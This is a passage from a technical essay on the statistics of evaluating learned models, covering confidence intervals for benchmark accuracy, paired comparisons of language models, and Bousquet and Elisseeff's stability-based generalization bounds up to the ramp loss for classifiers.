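For 1,000 examples the right-hand side is 4.5 points at a true accuracy of 50%, 2.8 points at 90% and 1.1 points at 99%. The true variance is unknown, but for the 0-1 loss it equals $R(1-R)$, so the interval can include every value of $R$ that satisfies the inequality, as in the Bernstein column. The second term does not depend on the variance and matters only for small samples. At 100 examples it is 2.5 points, enough to put the lower end of the interval below Hoeffding's.

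### Exact and approximate binomial intervals

With the 0-1 loss, general inequalities are unnecessary because the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, whose probabilities a computer can calculate exactly. The lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, is the accuracy at which a score at least as high as the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end is the accuracy at which a score at least as low would have that probability. The interval contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy is.

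The Wilson interval, from 1927, is an approximation. It treats the score $\hat a$ as normally distributed around the true accuracy $a$ and keeps every $a$ for which $\hat a$ lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from $a$ and not from $\hat a$. Solving for $a$, with $z = 1.96$, gives

$$\frac{\hat a + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

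This interval is centred on the score the model would have had with about two more right answers and two more wrong ones. The more familiar Wald interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error estimated from the observed score. It fails when a model gets everything right, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval has no width.

The exact calculation is easy for a model that makes no mistakes. A model with risk $R$ gets $n$ examples right in a row with probability $(1-R)^n$. Ruling out every risk for which this probability is below 5% leaves

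$$R \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model makes no mistakes on 100 test examples, its risk is at most about 3%, with 95% confidence. If it makes none on 1,000, the bound is 0.3%. Hoeffding's inequality gives one-sided margins of 12.2% and 3.9% for the same samples. Showing at the same confidence level that a model fails less than once in a thousand cases takes 2,995 examples with no mistakes, or about 4,740 with one.

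*Not the Same Protector* (2026) compares protective behaviour in three families of language models, with 30 answers for each combination of model and setting. It uses Wilson intervals because several behaviours appeared in none of the 30 answers or in all of them. A count of 0 out of 30 gives an interval from 0% to 11.4%, and 30 out of 30 gives 88.6% to 100%. All the answers concern a single vignette, so the intervals apply only to further answers to that vignette.

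### A robot that succeeded 61 times in 100

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a test in which language models steer a simulated humanoid robot through ten household and light industrial tasks, such as playing a melody on a toy piano or loading a washing machine. In this test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. The Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 51% to 70%, the Clopper-Pearson interval from 51% to 71%, and Hoeffding's from 47% to 75%.

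These intervals apply because the test scored a fixed model on fresh examples, as the theory requires. For each task, a model first had five practice episodes, from which it kept only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout, and each in a fresh run that started from a copy of the same files. If the model had kept adding to its notes during the test, one episode could have affected the next, and the 100 results would not have been independent. However, the fixed model here is GPT-6.2 Astra together with one particular set of notes. Another round of practice might have produced better or worse notes, and the intervals do not account for that variation.

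The 100 episodes are also not 100 draws from one distribution, because there are exactly ten for each task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at the piano, the abacus and the conveyor belt, and no model got any laundry into the machine, which leaves 31 successes in 60 episodes on the other six tasks. For estimating how the model would do on new scenes of these same ten tasks, the intervals are a little too wide, since tasks that it always or never completes add nothing to the variation. Going by the observed success rates, the standard error is at most about 3.9 points, against 4.9 for 100 draws from one distribution. The intervals are much too narrow for estimating how well the model steers humanoids at household work in general, because the episodes are clustered in only ten tasks, which Artificial Analysis picked.

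Artificial Analysis ranks the models by a different score, which gives partial credit for unfinished episodes. GPT-6.2 Astra's score is 71.0. Binomial methods do not work with partial credit, but Hoeffding's inequality does, because each episode still scores between 0 and 100. It gives an interval from 57 to 85.

### Benchmarks with few questions

Many tests of language models are now about this size or smaller. Examples in Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, include a mathematics competition with 15 problems and a set of 75 machine learning contests. They attribute the trend to the high cost of expert-written questions with reliable answers. One set of 510 labelled contracts cost an estimated $2 million.

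Bowyer and colleagues argue against the Wald interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (the CLT of their paper's title), the result that averages of many independent terms are approximately normally distributed. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, simulated 200 test results for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and measured each kind of interval's coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true accuracy. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. The Wald interval's coverage was 92.5% at 100 questions and lower with fewer. They describe this poor calibration as a fairly catastrophic failure, which seems too strong for 100 questions, where the interval misses the true accuracy 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

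It is also larger for very good and very bad models. A model with a true accuracy of 98% gets every question right on a 15-question test 74% of the time. The Wald interval is then the single point 100%, which misses the true value, so its coverage is at most 26%. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated twelve true accuracies between 2% and 98%, more than half of them within ten points of 0% or 100%. The Wald interval's average coverage was 69% at 15 questions and 91% at 100. Wilson's was close to 95% at both sizes, and Clopper-Pearson's was 97.6% overall. Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the score on the full benchmark as the truth. The Wald interval's coverage was then 85% at 15 questions and 95% at 100, so the simulations probably overstate how badly it does in ordinary use.

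The bootstrap estimates the spread of a score by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results. It also fell short in both studies, and Arawjo advises against using it with fewer than 100 questions.

An interval with an average coverage of 95% can have lower coverage in particular cases. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) puts the lowest coverage of the Wilson interval at 89%, for 11 questions and a true accuracy of 95%. Such a model gets nine or fewer right about one time in ten, and the Wilson interval for nine out of eleven ends just below 95%, so it misses the true accuracy. The coverage of the Clopper-Pearson interval never drops below its stated level, but the interval is somewhat wider. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too cautious and recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating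 all accuracies as equally likely. For the 61 successes in 100 episodes, the Bayesian interval is also about 51% to 70%. The choice between these methods matters far less than avoiding the Wald interval on a small test. Where somebody is relying on the 95% as a guarantee, as in a safety test, Clopper-Pearson seems the better choice.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Usually people want to know which of two models is better. Suppose that model A gets 80% of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 82%. If the two had answered separate sets of questions, the variances of their scores would add up, and the standard error of the difference would be

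$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{1000} + \frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{1000}} \approx 0.0175,$$

or 1.75 points. The observed difference of two points is about 1.1 standard errors, which is well within the range of chance. By the same formula, GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the humanoid test, 61 successes to 43, is 2.6 standard errors. Claude Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Sol, 43 to 41, is 0.3.

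If both models answered the same 1,000 questions, the formula ignores useful information. A question that both get right, or both get wrong, contributes exactly zero to the difference. Let $p_B$ be the share of questions that only B gets right and $p_A$ the share that only A gets right. The difference in scores is $p_B - p_A$, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_A + p_B - (p_B - p_A)^2}{n}}.$$

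If the models disagree on only 6% of the questions, B must be the only one right on 40 of them and A on 20, since B is ahead by 20. The standard error is then 0.77 points, so B's lead is about 2.6 standard errors, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.5 to 3.5 points. The scores are the same as before, but now there is fairly good evidence that B is better.

The gain depends on how often the models disagree. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on 30.8% of the questions, and the paired and unpaired formulas would give the same result. A disagreement rate of 6% implies a high correlation, about 0.8, between the two models' results. Miller, who recommends paired comparison because it reduces variance without requiring more questions, uses correlations between 0.37 and 0.64 in a set of made-up examples. At 0.5, the models in our example would disagree on about 15% of the questions,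 and B's lead would be 1.6 standard errors. The disagreement rate can't be computed from two published scores, so a paired comparison requires both models' results on each question.

The paired version of the Wald interval is also unreliable on small tests. Bowyer and colleagues found that every non-Bayesian method they tried for paired results had far too little coverage with few questions, and they recommend a Bayesian one. Arawjo compared that method with an older one by Bonett and Price, which adds one question to each of the two kinds of disagreement before calculating the standard error. In the synthetic tests, the Bonett-Price interval had a worst-case coverage of 92%, against 89% for the Bayesian method, and it is much faster to compute. To decide whether two models differ, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which uses only the disagreements. If they split 40 to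 20, the test calculates the probability that 60 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly, counting splits of exactly 40 to 20 at half weight. This probability is about 1%.

With more than two models, the number of comparisons grows quickly, and some differences will look convincing by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six openly available models on the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. A single regression covers all six models and includes a separate effect for each question, which extends pairing to any number of models. NIST took a similar approach to 22 models on three benchmarks, and reports that such regressions often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The added precision depends on assumptions about how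 question difficulty varies that Hoeffding's inequality and the binomial intervals do not need.

Mandujano Reyes concludes that claims that one model outranks another are justified only if the analysis accounts for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons. Six models make fifteen pairs. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which leaves 0.33% for each pair. B's lead over A, with its probability of about 1%, is significant if A and B are the only models in the test, but not if they are two of six and the researcher compares every pair.

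## Training error in regression: the theorem of Bousquet and Elisseeff

Intervals like these require examples that were not used to fit the model. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, point out that researchers rarely have such examples to spare, and that if they did, they would add them to the training data. The error must then be estimated from the same examples used to fit the model. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to this estimate because the losses being averaged are not independent. Each one depends on the fitted model, and therefore on all $m$ examples.

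The worst case is still the function that memorizes its training examples. *Stability Results in Learning Theory* (Rakhlin, Mukherjee and Poggio, 2005) describes a learner that produces such functions. The inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the correct output is always 1. The fitted model outputs 1 for inputs in its training sample and 0 for all others, so its generalization gap is 1 for every sample.

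### A bound for every function, or for one

The older remedy is to prove that the training error is close to the risk for every function the algorithm could possibly return, all at the same time. It then doesn't matter which function the algorithm picks, or how. Kearns and Ron (1997), in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, quote a bound of this type for classifiers from the statistician Vladimir Vapnik. It depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class of functions, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions in the class can label in every possible way. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function $h$ in the class satisfies

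$$|R_{\text{emp}}(h) - R(h)| < 2\sqrt{\frac{d\,(\ln(2m/d) + 1) + \ln(9/\delta)}{m}}.$$

For a class of VC dimension 10 with 10,000 training examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 19 percentage points. Hoeffding's margin for a test set of the same size is 1.4 points.

Bounds like this are loose because they must hold for the worst function in the class, even if the algorithm would never return it. Rakhlin and colleagues give the extreme case of an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same function. Hoeffding's inequality alone then bounds the gap between training error and true error, whatever the size of the class. *Algorithmic Stability and Generalization Performance*, Bousquet and Elisseeff's first and shorter paper on the subject, gives the more realistic case of a neural network trained with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Both versions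 search the same set of functions, so a bound for the whole set is the same for both, although the fitted networks may perform differently.

Some useful methods choose from a class of functions whose VC dimension is infinite, so a bound for the whole class gives no information. Sutherland's lecture notes *Stability, Regularization, and Convex Problems* (2023) give the example of kernel ridge regression with a universal kernel, which could in principle return any function from a class with no limit on its complexity.

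Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore replace the probability that the worst function in a class $\mathcal{F}$ has a large gap,

$$P\Big(\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} |R_{\text{emp}}(f) - R(f)| > \varepsilon\Big),$$

with the probability that the one function returned by the algorithm has a large gap,

$$P\big(|R_{\text{emp}}(A_S) - R(A_S)| > \varepsilon\big).$$

To bound this, they need to know how much the fitted model changes when the training sample changes slightly.

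### Stability before 2002

The idea came from work on nearest-neighbour rules in the 1970s. A $k$-local rule labels a new input using only the $k$ training examples closest to it. Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, proved that for any such rule and any population, the mean squared difference between the risk and the leave-one-out error is at most a constant divided by $m$. The constant depends only on $k$ and the number of possible labels.

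Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds for Potential Function Rules*, state the reason as a lemma. For any classification rule that ignores the order of its training examples,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - R_{\text{loo}})^2\big] \le \frac{1}{2m} + 3p,$$

where $p$ is the probability that dropping one training example changes the label given to a new input. For a $k$-local rule, the dropped example can matter only if it was among the $k$ closest, and the probability of that is $k/m$. With one neighbour and 10,000 examples, the leave-one-out error is therefore within 1.9 points of the risk in root mean square, although the VC dimension is infinite.

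Without stability, the leave-one-out error can be far from the risk, even for a trivial rule. Kearns and Ron consider a problem with only one possible input, whose label is decided by a fair coin, and an algorithm that always predicts the more common label in its sample. The risk is 50%. A sample of 100 examples splits evenly between the two labels about 8% of the time. Leaving out any one example of an even split puts its label in the minority, so the refitted model gets that example wrong, and the leave-one-out error is 100%.

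Kearns and Ron gave the name hypothesis stability to the property behind Devroye and Wagner's lemma, and introduced a weaker property, error stability. They proved that every algorithm that minimizes the training error over a class of finite VC dimension has error stability, and that its leave-one-out error is not a much worse estimate of accuracy than its training error. They called these results sanity checks, because people use the leave-one-out error hoping it is a much better estimate. Most of this work was about classification and the leave-one-out error, and Bousquet and Elisseeff extended it to regression and the training error.

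### Three definitions

All three definitions compare the model fitted to a sample $S$ with the model fitted to the same sample without its $i$-th example.

An algorithm has **uniform stability** $\beta$ if, for every sample $S$ of size $m$, every $i$ and every example $z$,

$$|\ell(A_S, z) - \ell(A_{S^{\setminus i}}, z)| \le \beta.$$

It has **hypothesis stability** $\beta$ if this change is at most $\beta$ on average over the sample and a new example: for every $i$,

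$$\mathbb{E}_{S,z}\big[\,|\ell(A_S, z) - \ell(A_{S^{\setminus i}}, z)|\,\big] \le \beta.$$

It has **error stability** $\beta$ if the risk changes by at most $\beta$: for every $S$ and $i$,

$$|R(A_S) - R(A_{S^{\setminus i}})| \le \beta.$$

Uniform stability is the strongest and implies the other two. Hypothesis stability is stronger than error stability in the sense that the losses can change a lot at many points while their average stays the same. Hypothesis stability implies error stability only on average over samples. Bousquet and Elisseeff state the implication without this qualification, but their definition of error stability has to hold for every sample.

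The memorizing learner shows how much the choice of stability definition matters. Leaving out one training example changes its output only at that example's input, and a new example has probability zero of landing there. Its hypothesis stability and error stability are therefore both 0, the best possible value, yet its generalization gap is 1. Kutin and Niyogi (2002), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, use a similar learner to show that error stability alone cannot bound the gap. The memorizing learner's leave-one-out error is 1, equal to its risk, because each refitted model gets the left-out example wrong. Its uniform stability is 1, the worst possible value, because leaving out an example raises the loss there from 0 to 1.

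An algorithm that predicts the average price in its training sample for every house does well by the standard of uniform stability. Suppose that prices lie between 0 and \$1 million and that the loss is the absolute difference between predicted and actual prices. Removing one of the $m$ houses in the sample changes the average by at most \$1 million divided by $m$, and it changes the loss on any house by no more than that. With 10,000 houses, $\beta$ is at most \$100.

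### The theorem and its proof

Let $A$ be a deterministic algorithm that ignores the order of its examples and has uniform stability $\beta$, and let its loss always lie between 0 and $M$. Then for every $m$ and every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training sample,

$$R \le R_{\text{emp}} + 2\beta + (4m\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

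This is Theorem 12 in Bousquet and Elisseeff's paper. The proof applies McDiarmid's inequality to the generalization gap, $R - R_{\text{emp}}$, as a function of the $m$ independent training examples. It needs a bound on how much replacing one example can change the gap and a bound on the gap's expected value.

Replace the $i$-th example $z_i$ with a fresh one, $z_i'$, and call the new sample $S^i$. Removing $z_i$ changes the loss at any point by at most $\beta$, and so does adding $z_i'$, so the replacement changes the loss at any point by at most $2\beta$. The risk is an average of such losses and also changes by at most $2\beta$. The training error changes for two reasons. The losses on the $m-1$ examples that stay each change by at most $2\beta$, because the model is different. The remaining term goes from the old model's loss on $z_i$ to the new model's loss on $z_i'$. These are different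 examples, so stability is no help, but both losses lie between 0 and $M$ and the term carries a weight of $1/m$. In total, the training error changes by at most $2\beta + M/m$, and the gap by at most

$$c_i = 4\beta + \frac{M}{m}.$$

For the average gap, note that the order of the examples is irrelevant, so the expected training error equals the expected loss on any single training example, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(A_S, z_i)]$. Since $z_i$ and $z_i'$ come from the same distribution, exchanging their roles leaves the expectation unchanged, and it also equals $\mathbb{E}[\ell(A_{S^i}, z_i')]$. The expected risk is the expected loss on an example that the model has not seen, which is $\mathbb{E}[\ell(A_S, z_i')]$. Therefore

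$$\mathbb{E}[R - R_{\text{emp}}] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A_S, z_i') - \ell(A_{S^i}, z_i')\big] \le 2\beta.$$

The right-hand side compares two models on the same example. One was fitted without that example and the other with it, and their training samples differ in one place.

The sum of the squares of the $c_i$ is $m(4\beta + M/m)^2 = (4m\beta + M)^2/m$, so McDiarmid's inequality gives

$$P\big(R - R_{\text{emp}} \ge 2\beta + \varepsilon\big) \le \exp\left(\frac{-2m\varepsilon^2}{(4m\beta + M)^2}\right).$$

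Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the theorem. The same argument with the signs reversed bounds how far the training error can lie above the risk.

Uniform stability makes the $c_i$ small, so the gap is nearly constant, and it also makes the expected gap small, so that constant is close to zero. Concentration alone would not show that the gap is small, since the memorizing learner's gap is exactly 1 for every sample. That learner is not uniformly stable, because its loss at a point depends entirely on whether the point was in the training sample.

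For an algorithm that always returns the same function, $\beta$ is 0 and the bound becomes $M\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2m}$, the one-sided Hoeffding margin for a fixed model. For the average house price with 10,000 houses and $\delta = 0.05$, that margin would be about \$12,200. With $\beta$ at \$100, the theorem gives \$61,400, five times as much. Some of the excess comes from treating each replacement as a removal followed by an addition. Sutherland proves a version that starts from $\gamma$, the largest effect of replacing an example:

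$$R \le R_{\text{emp}} + \gamma + (2m\gamma + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Replacing one house also moves the average price by at most \$100, so $\gamma$ is no larger than $\beta$ here, and the margin falls to \$36,800.

A model can have a small gap between its training error and true error and still predict badly. Predicting the average price for every house gives poor estimates, and the theorem guarantees only that the training error will also be large. Sutherland notes that we want an algorithm that is stable and also fits its training data well.

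Bousquet and Elisseeff also prove bounds from weaker, averaged conditions. For the training error, it is enough that leaving out an example changes the loss on that same example by at most some $\beta_2$ on average. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R \le R_{\text{emp}} + \sqrt{\frac{M^2 + 12Mm\beta_2}{2m\delta}}.$$

The proof uses only the mean square of the gap, so this margin is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the failure probability. Lowering $\delta$ from one in twenty to one in a million makes the margin 224 times as wide. The same change roughly doubles the margin in the theorem for uniform stability.

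### The leave-one-out version

For the leave-one-out error, the bound is

$$R \le R_{\text{loo}} + \beta + (4m\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

In the leave-one-out bound, the term $2\beta$ becomes $\beta$, because the leave-one-out error equals on average the risk of a model fitted to $m-1$ examples, and one more example changes the risk by at most $\beta$. The rest of the proof is nearly the same, but it contains a small mistake. The models in the leave-one-out error are trained on $m-1$ examples, so the relevant stability is $\beta_{m-1}$. Bousquet and Elisseeff bound this by $\beta_m$, but $\beta_{m-1}$ is normally slightly larger, since stability improves with more data. Using $\beta_{m-1}$ throughout repairs the proof. If $\beta$ is proportional to $1/m$, the two values differ by a factor of $m/(m-1)$, which hardly matters.

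Each of the two bounds holds with probability $1-\delta$ separately. Someone who wants to rely on both at once should use $\delta/2$ in each.

The training error has a reputation for optimism, but it has almost the same guarantee as the leave-one-out error because uniform stability forces the two to be close. An algorithm whose training error is much too low cannot be stable in this sense, so the theorem does not apply to it.

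### Why the stability must shrink like 1/m

The number $\beta$ appears twice in the theorem. The term $2\beta$ is small whenever $\beta$ is small, but in the other term $\beta$ is multiplied by $4m\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2m)}$, which gives $\beta\sqrt{8m\ln(1/\delta)}$. This grows with $m$ unless $\beta$ falls fast enough. The table gives the whole margin for a loss between 0 and 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, for four ways in which $\beta$ might depend on $m$.

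| Training examples | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 1/m$ | $\beta = 1/m^{3/4}$ | $\beta = 1/\sqrt{m}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.061 | 0.50 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0061 | 0.16 | 4.9 |

If $\beta$ is proportional to $1/m$, the margin shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m}$, as it does for a fixed model, but with a worse constant. Rosasco and Poggio point out in their lecture slides *Generalization and Stability* that greater stability does not improve this rate. If $\beta$ shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{m}$, the bound is vacuous however much data there is. With a million examples, removing one changes such an algorithm's loss at any point by at most 0.001. It seems strange that the theorem gives no useful guarantee about its training error, and later work showed that this is a limitation of the bound rather than of the algorithm.

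### How a penalty makes an algorithm stable

Simply choosing the model with the lowest training error does not produce uniform stability. Kutin and Niyogi consider an algorithm that picks the best of a finite list of classifiers. For some samples, changing one example makes the algorithm switch to another classifier, and the loss jumps by as much as the two classifiers disagree. Such samples may be very rare, but uniform stability has to hold for every sample, so collecting more data does not help.

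Regularization removes these jumps by adding a penalty for complicated functions. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove this for kernel methods, which include support vector machines and ridge regression. A kernel $k(x, x')$ is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. It generates a space of functions in which every function $f$ has a norm $\|f\|_k$, roughly a measure of how sharply it varies. The algorithm returns the function that minimizes

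$$J(g) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \ell(g, z_j) + \lambda \|g\|_k^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The proof uses two more constants. The number $\kappa$ is such that $k(x,x)$ never exceeds $\kappa^2$, which for functions in this space implies $|f(x)| \le \kappa\|f\|_k$ at every input $x$. The number $\sigma$ limits how steep the loss is: if a prediction changes by some amount, the loss changes by at most $\sigma$ times that amount. The loss must also be a convex function of the prediction. Under these conditions, the algorithm has uniform stability

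$$\beta \le \frac{\sigma^2\kappa^2}{2\lambda m}.$$

The proof is short if one uses the curvature of the penalty, as Sutherland does. Let $f$ be the minimizer of $J$, let $J'$ be the same objective without the term for $z_i$, let $f'$ be its minimizer, and write $\Delta = f' - f$. The loss terms are convex, and the penalty curves upwards in every direction, so moving away from a minimizer raises the objective by at least $\lambda$ times the squared distance:

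$$J(f') \ge J(f) + \lambda\|\Delta\|_k^2, \qquad J'(f) \ge J'(f') + \lambda\|\Delta\|_k^2.$$

Add the two inequalities. Since $J$ and $J'$ differ only in the term $\ell(\cdot, z_i)/m$, almost everything cancels, and what remains is

$$2\lambda\|\Delta\|_k^2 \le \frac{1}{m}\big(\ell(f', z_i) - \ell(f, z_i)\big) \le \frac{\sigma}{m}|\Delta(x_i)| \le \frac{\sigma\kappa}{m}\|\Delta\|_k.$$

Dividing by $2\lambda\|\Delta\|_k$ gives $\|\Delta\|_k \le \sigma\kappa/(2\lambda m)$. The loss at any example $z$ with input $x$ therefore changes by at most $\sigma|\Delta(x)| \le \sigma\kappa\|\Delta\|_k \le \sigma^2\kappa^2/(2\lambda m)$, as claimed. Intuitively, the penalty gives the objective a curvature of at least $2\lambda$, and a single example can change its slope by at most $\sigma\kappa/m$, so the minimizer moves by at most the change in slope divided by the curvature.

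In this proof the objective without $z_i$ still divides by $m$, whereas an algorithm given only $m-1$ examples would divide by $m-1$. This makes no difference for the training error, because the proof of the theorem removes $z_i$ only as an intermediate step between $S$ and $S^i$, and $f'$ works equally well for that step. For the leave-one-out error, dividing by $m$ is equivalent to refitting on the remaining $m-1$ examples with a penalty weight of $\lambda m/(m-1)$ instead of $\lambda$.

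A similar result holds for algorithms that learn weights for a fixed collection of models. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the relative entropy between the learned weights and some starting weights, which measures how far apart they are, then $\beta$ is at most $M^2/(\lambda m)$.

### The price of stability

Support vector regression is a convenient test case. Its loss ignores errors smaller than a chosen tolerance and otherwise counts the part of the error above the tolerance, so $\sigma = 1$. Suppose it predicts house prices in units of \$1 million from 10,000 examples, with a kernel for which $\kappa = 1$. Then $\beta$ is at most $1/(2\lambda m)$. The theorem also needs a value for $M$. The objective at the function that is zero everywhere is at most 1, so at the minimizer the penalty is at most 1 as well. No prediction can then exceed $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$ in size, and $M = 1 + 1/\sqrt{\lambda}$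 is safe. (Bousquet and Elisseeff's own example leaves out the 1, which cannot be right, since a heavily penalized model predicts nearly zero for every house and can be wrong by almost the full price.)

With $\lambda = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is about \$49,000. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it is \$297,000. With $\lambda = 0.01$ it is \$2.6 million, which is useless, because predicting \$500,000 for every house is never wrong by more than \$500,000.

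The strong penalty also limits how large the predictions can be. By the proof above, removing one example from the objective changes any prediction by at most $1/(2\lambda m)$. Removing all $m$ examples, one after another, leaves only the penalty, whose minimizer predicts zero everywhere. So the original predictions were at most $1/(2\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the model can never value a house at more than \$500,000, whatever the data. Its training error is a reliable estimate of its risk, but both will be high if many of the houses are expensive.

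Bousquet and Elisseeff summarize the result for regularized algorithms as a margin of order $1/(\lambda\sqrt{m})$, which shrinks only if $\lambda$ stays well above $1/\sqrt{m}$. Good performance may require a smaller $\lambda$. Sutherland shows that the $\lambda$ that minimizes a bound on the expected risk is proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$, and at that value the high-probability margin stays constant as the sample grows. In their first paper, Bousquet and Elisseeff cite work suggesting that the best $\lambda$ shrinks even faster, almost like $1/m$, in which case their exponential bound does not converge. They suspected that this happens because McDiarmid's inequality estimates the variance poorly. In 2002 they thought that a margin of order $1/\sqrt{\lambda m}$ should be possible, and left it as an open problem.

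## Classification: why accuracy itself is not smooth

The regression theorem, Theorem 12, allows any loss between 0 and $M$, so it also covers the 0-1 loss. But its margin is small only if the uniform stability $\beta$ is small. The 0-1 loss at any point is either 0 or 1, so if removing a training example changes it at all, it changes by 1. As Bousquet and Elisseeff point out, the uniform stability of a classifier is therefore either 0 or 1.

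If the uniform stability is 0, removing a training example never changes any predicted label. Replacing examples one at a time can turn any sample of size $m$ into any other, so every sample of that size yields the same classifier, and the algorithm learns nothing from its data. If the uniform stability is 1, the theorem's margin for 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$ is about 490, although an error rate cannot exceed 1.

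The crude spam filter from the first section, which looks only at links, has a uniform stability of 1. Some training samples contain exactly one more spam message with a link than harmless messages with a link. Removing one of these spam messages leaves a tie, so the filter starts letting every message with a link through, and its loss on a spam message with a link jumps from 0 to 1. With 10,000 training messages, the chance of drawing a sample so close to a tie is less than one in $10^{70}$, but uniform stability is a worst case over all samples, so this rarity does not lower it.

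Kutin and Niyogi use a weaker definition, in which replacing one training example changes the loss by at most $\beta$ at every point, except for a share of training samples that shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows. The spam filter meets this definition with $\beta = 0$. For such an algorithm and the 0-1 loss, the probability that the generalization gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most $4e^{-m\varepsilon^2/160}$ if $m$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ is below a certain constant. The exponent is 320 times smaller than Hoeffding's for a fixed model. If 10,000 examples are enough for the result to apply, the margin is about 26 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a fresh test set.

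Even this definition excludes some sensible algorithms. In another of Kutin and Niyogi's examples, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label is negative below an unknown threshold and positive above it. The learner finds the highest negative example $a$ and the lowest positive example $b$, and puts its threshold at $a + \bar{x}(b-a)$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average of all the training inputs. Replacing any example shifts this average, which moves the threshold and changes the label of every input between the old and new thresholds. The largest change in the loss is therefore 1 for practically every sample, even though with 10,000 evenly spread inputs the interval from $a$ to $b$ typically covers only about 0.02% of the range. To include this learner, Kutin and Niyogi define training stability, which considers only the losses on the training examples. The resulting bound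 is still exponential, but its exponent is smaller by a further factor of nine.

### Replacing the jump with a ramp

Bousquet and Elisseeff keep uniform stability and change the loss instead. Many classifiers, including support vector machines and boosted ensembles, first compute a real number $f(x)$ and then output only its sign. If the labels are 1 and −1, the product $yf(x)$ is positive when the predicted label is right and negative when it is wrong, and its size shows how clear the decision was. (Papers on classification call this product the margin, which has nothing to do with a margin of error.)

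An algorithm has **classification stability** $\beta$ if removing any one training example changes the number $f(x)$ by at most $\beta$, for every sample and every input $x$. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) extends this definition to weighted training examples, where removing an example means setting its weight to zero.

The new loss falls gradually from 1 to 0 as $yf(x)$ rises from 0 to a chosen width $\tau$:

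$$\ell_\tau(f, z) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } yf(x) \le 0, \\ 1 - yf(x)/\tau & \text{if } 0 \le yf(x) \le \tau, \\ 0 & \text{if } yf(x) \ge \tau. \end{cases}$$

Bousquet and Elisseeff write $\gamma$ for the width, though $\gamma$ already stands for the effect of replacing an example. Later papers, such as *Graph-based Generalization Bounds for Learning Binary Relations* (2013), call this function the **ramp loss**.

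The slope of the ramp loss is never steeper than $1/\tau$. If removing an example changes $f(x)$ by at most $\beta$, the ramp loss changes by at most $\beta/\tau$, so the algorithm has uniform stability $\beta/\tau$ with respect to the ramp loss. Suppose the correct label is 1, and removing an example moves $f(x)$ from 0.00002 to −0.00003. The 0-1 loss jumps from 0 to 1, but with $\tau = 1$ the ramp loss only rises from 0.99998 to 1.

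Lugosi and Pawlak had already combined a smoothed error count with McDiarmid's inequality in 1994, for algorithms that estimate the probability of each label. Bousquet and Elisseeff require only that the algorithm output a number whose sign gives the predicted label.

Their Theorem 17 follows almost at once. Let $R$ be the true error rate and $R^\tau_{\text{emp}}$ the average ramp loss on the training examples. If the algorithm has classification stability $\beta$, then for any $\tau$ fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

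$$R \le R^\tau_{\text{emp}} + \frac{2\beta}{\tau} + \left(\frac{4m\beta}{\tau} + 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

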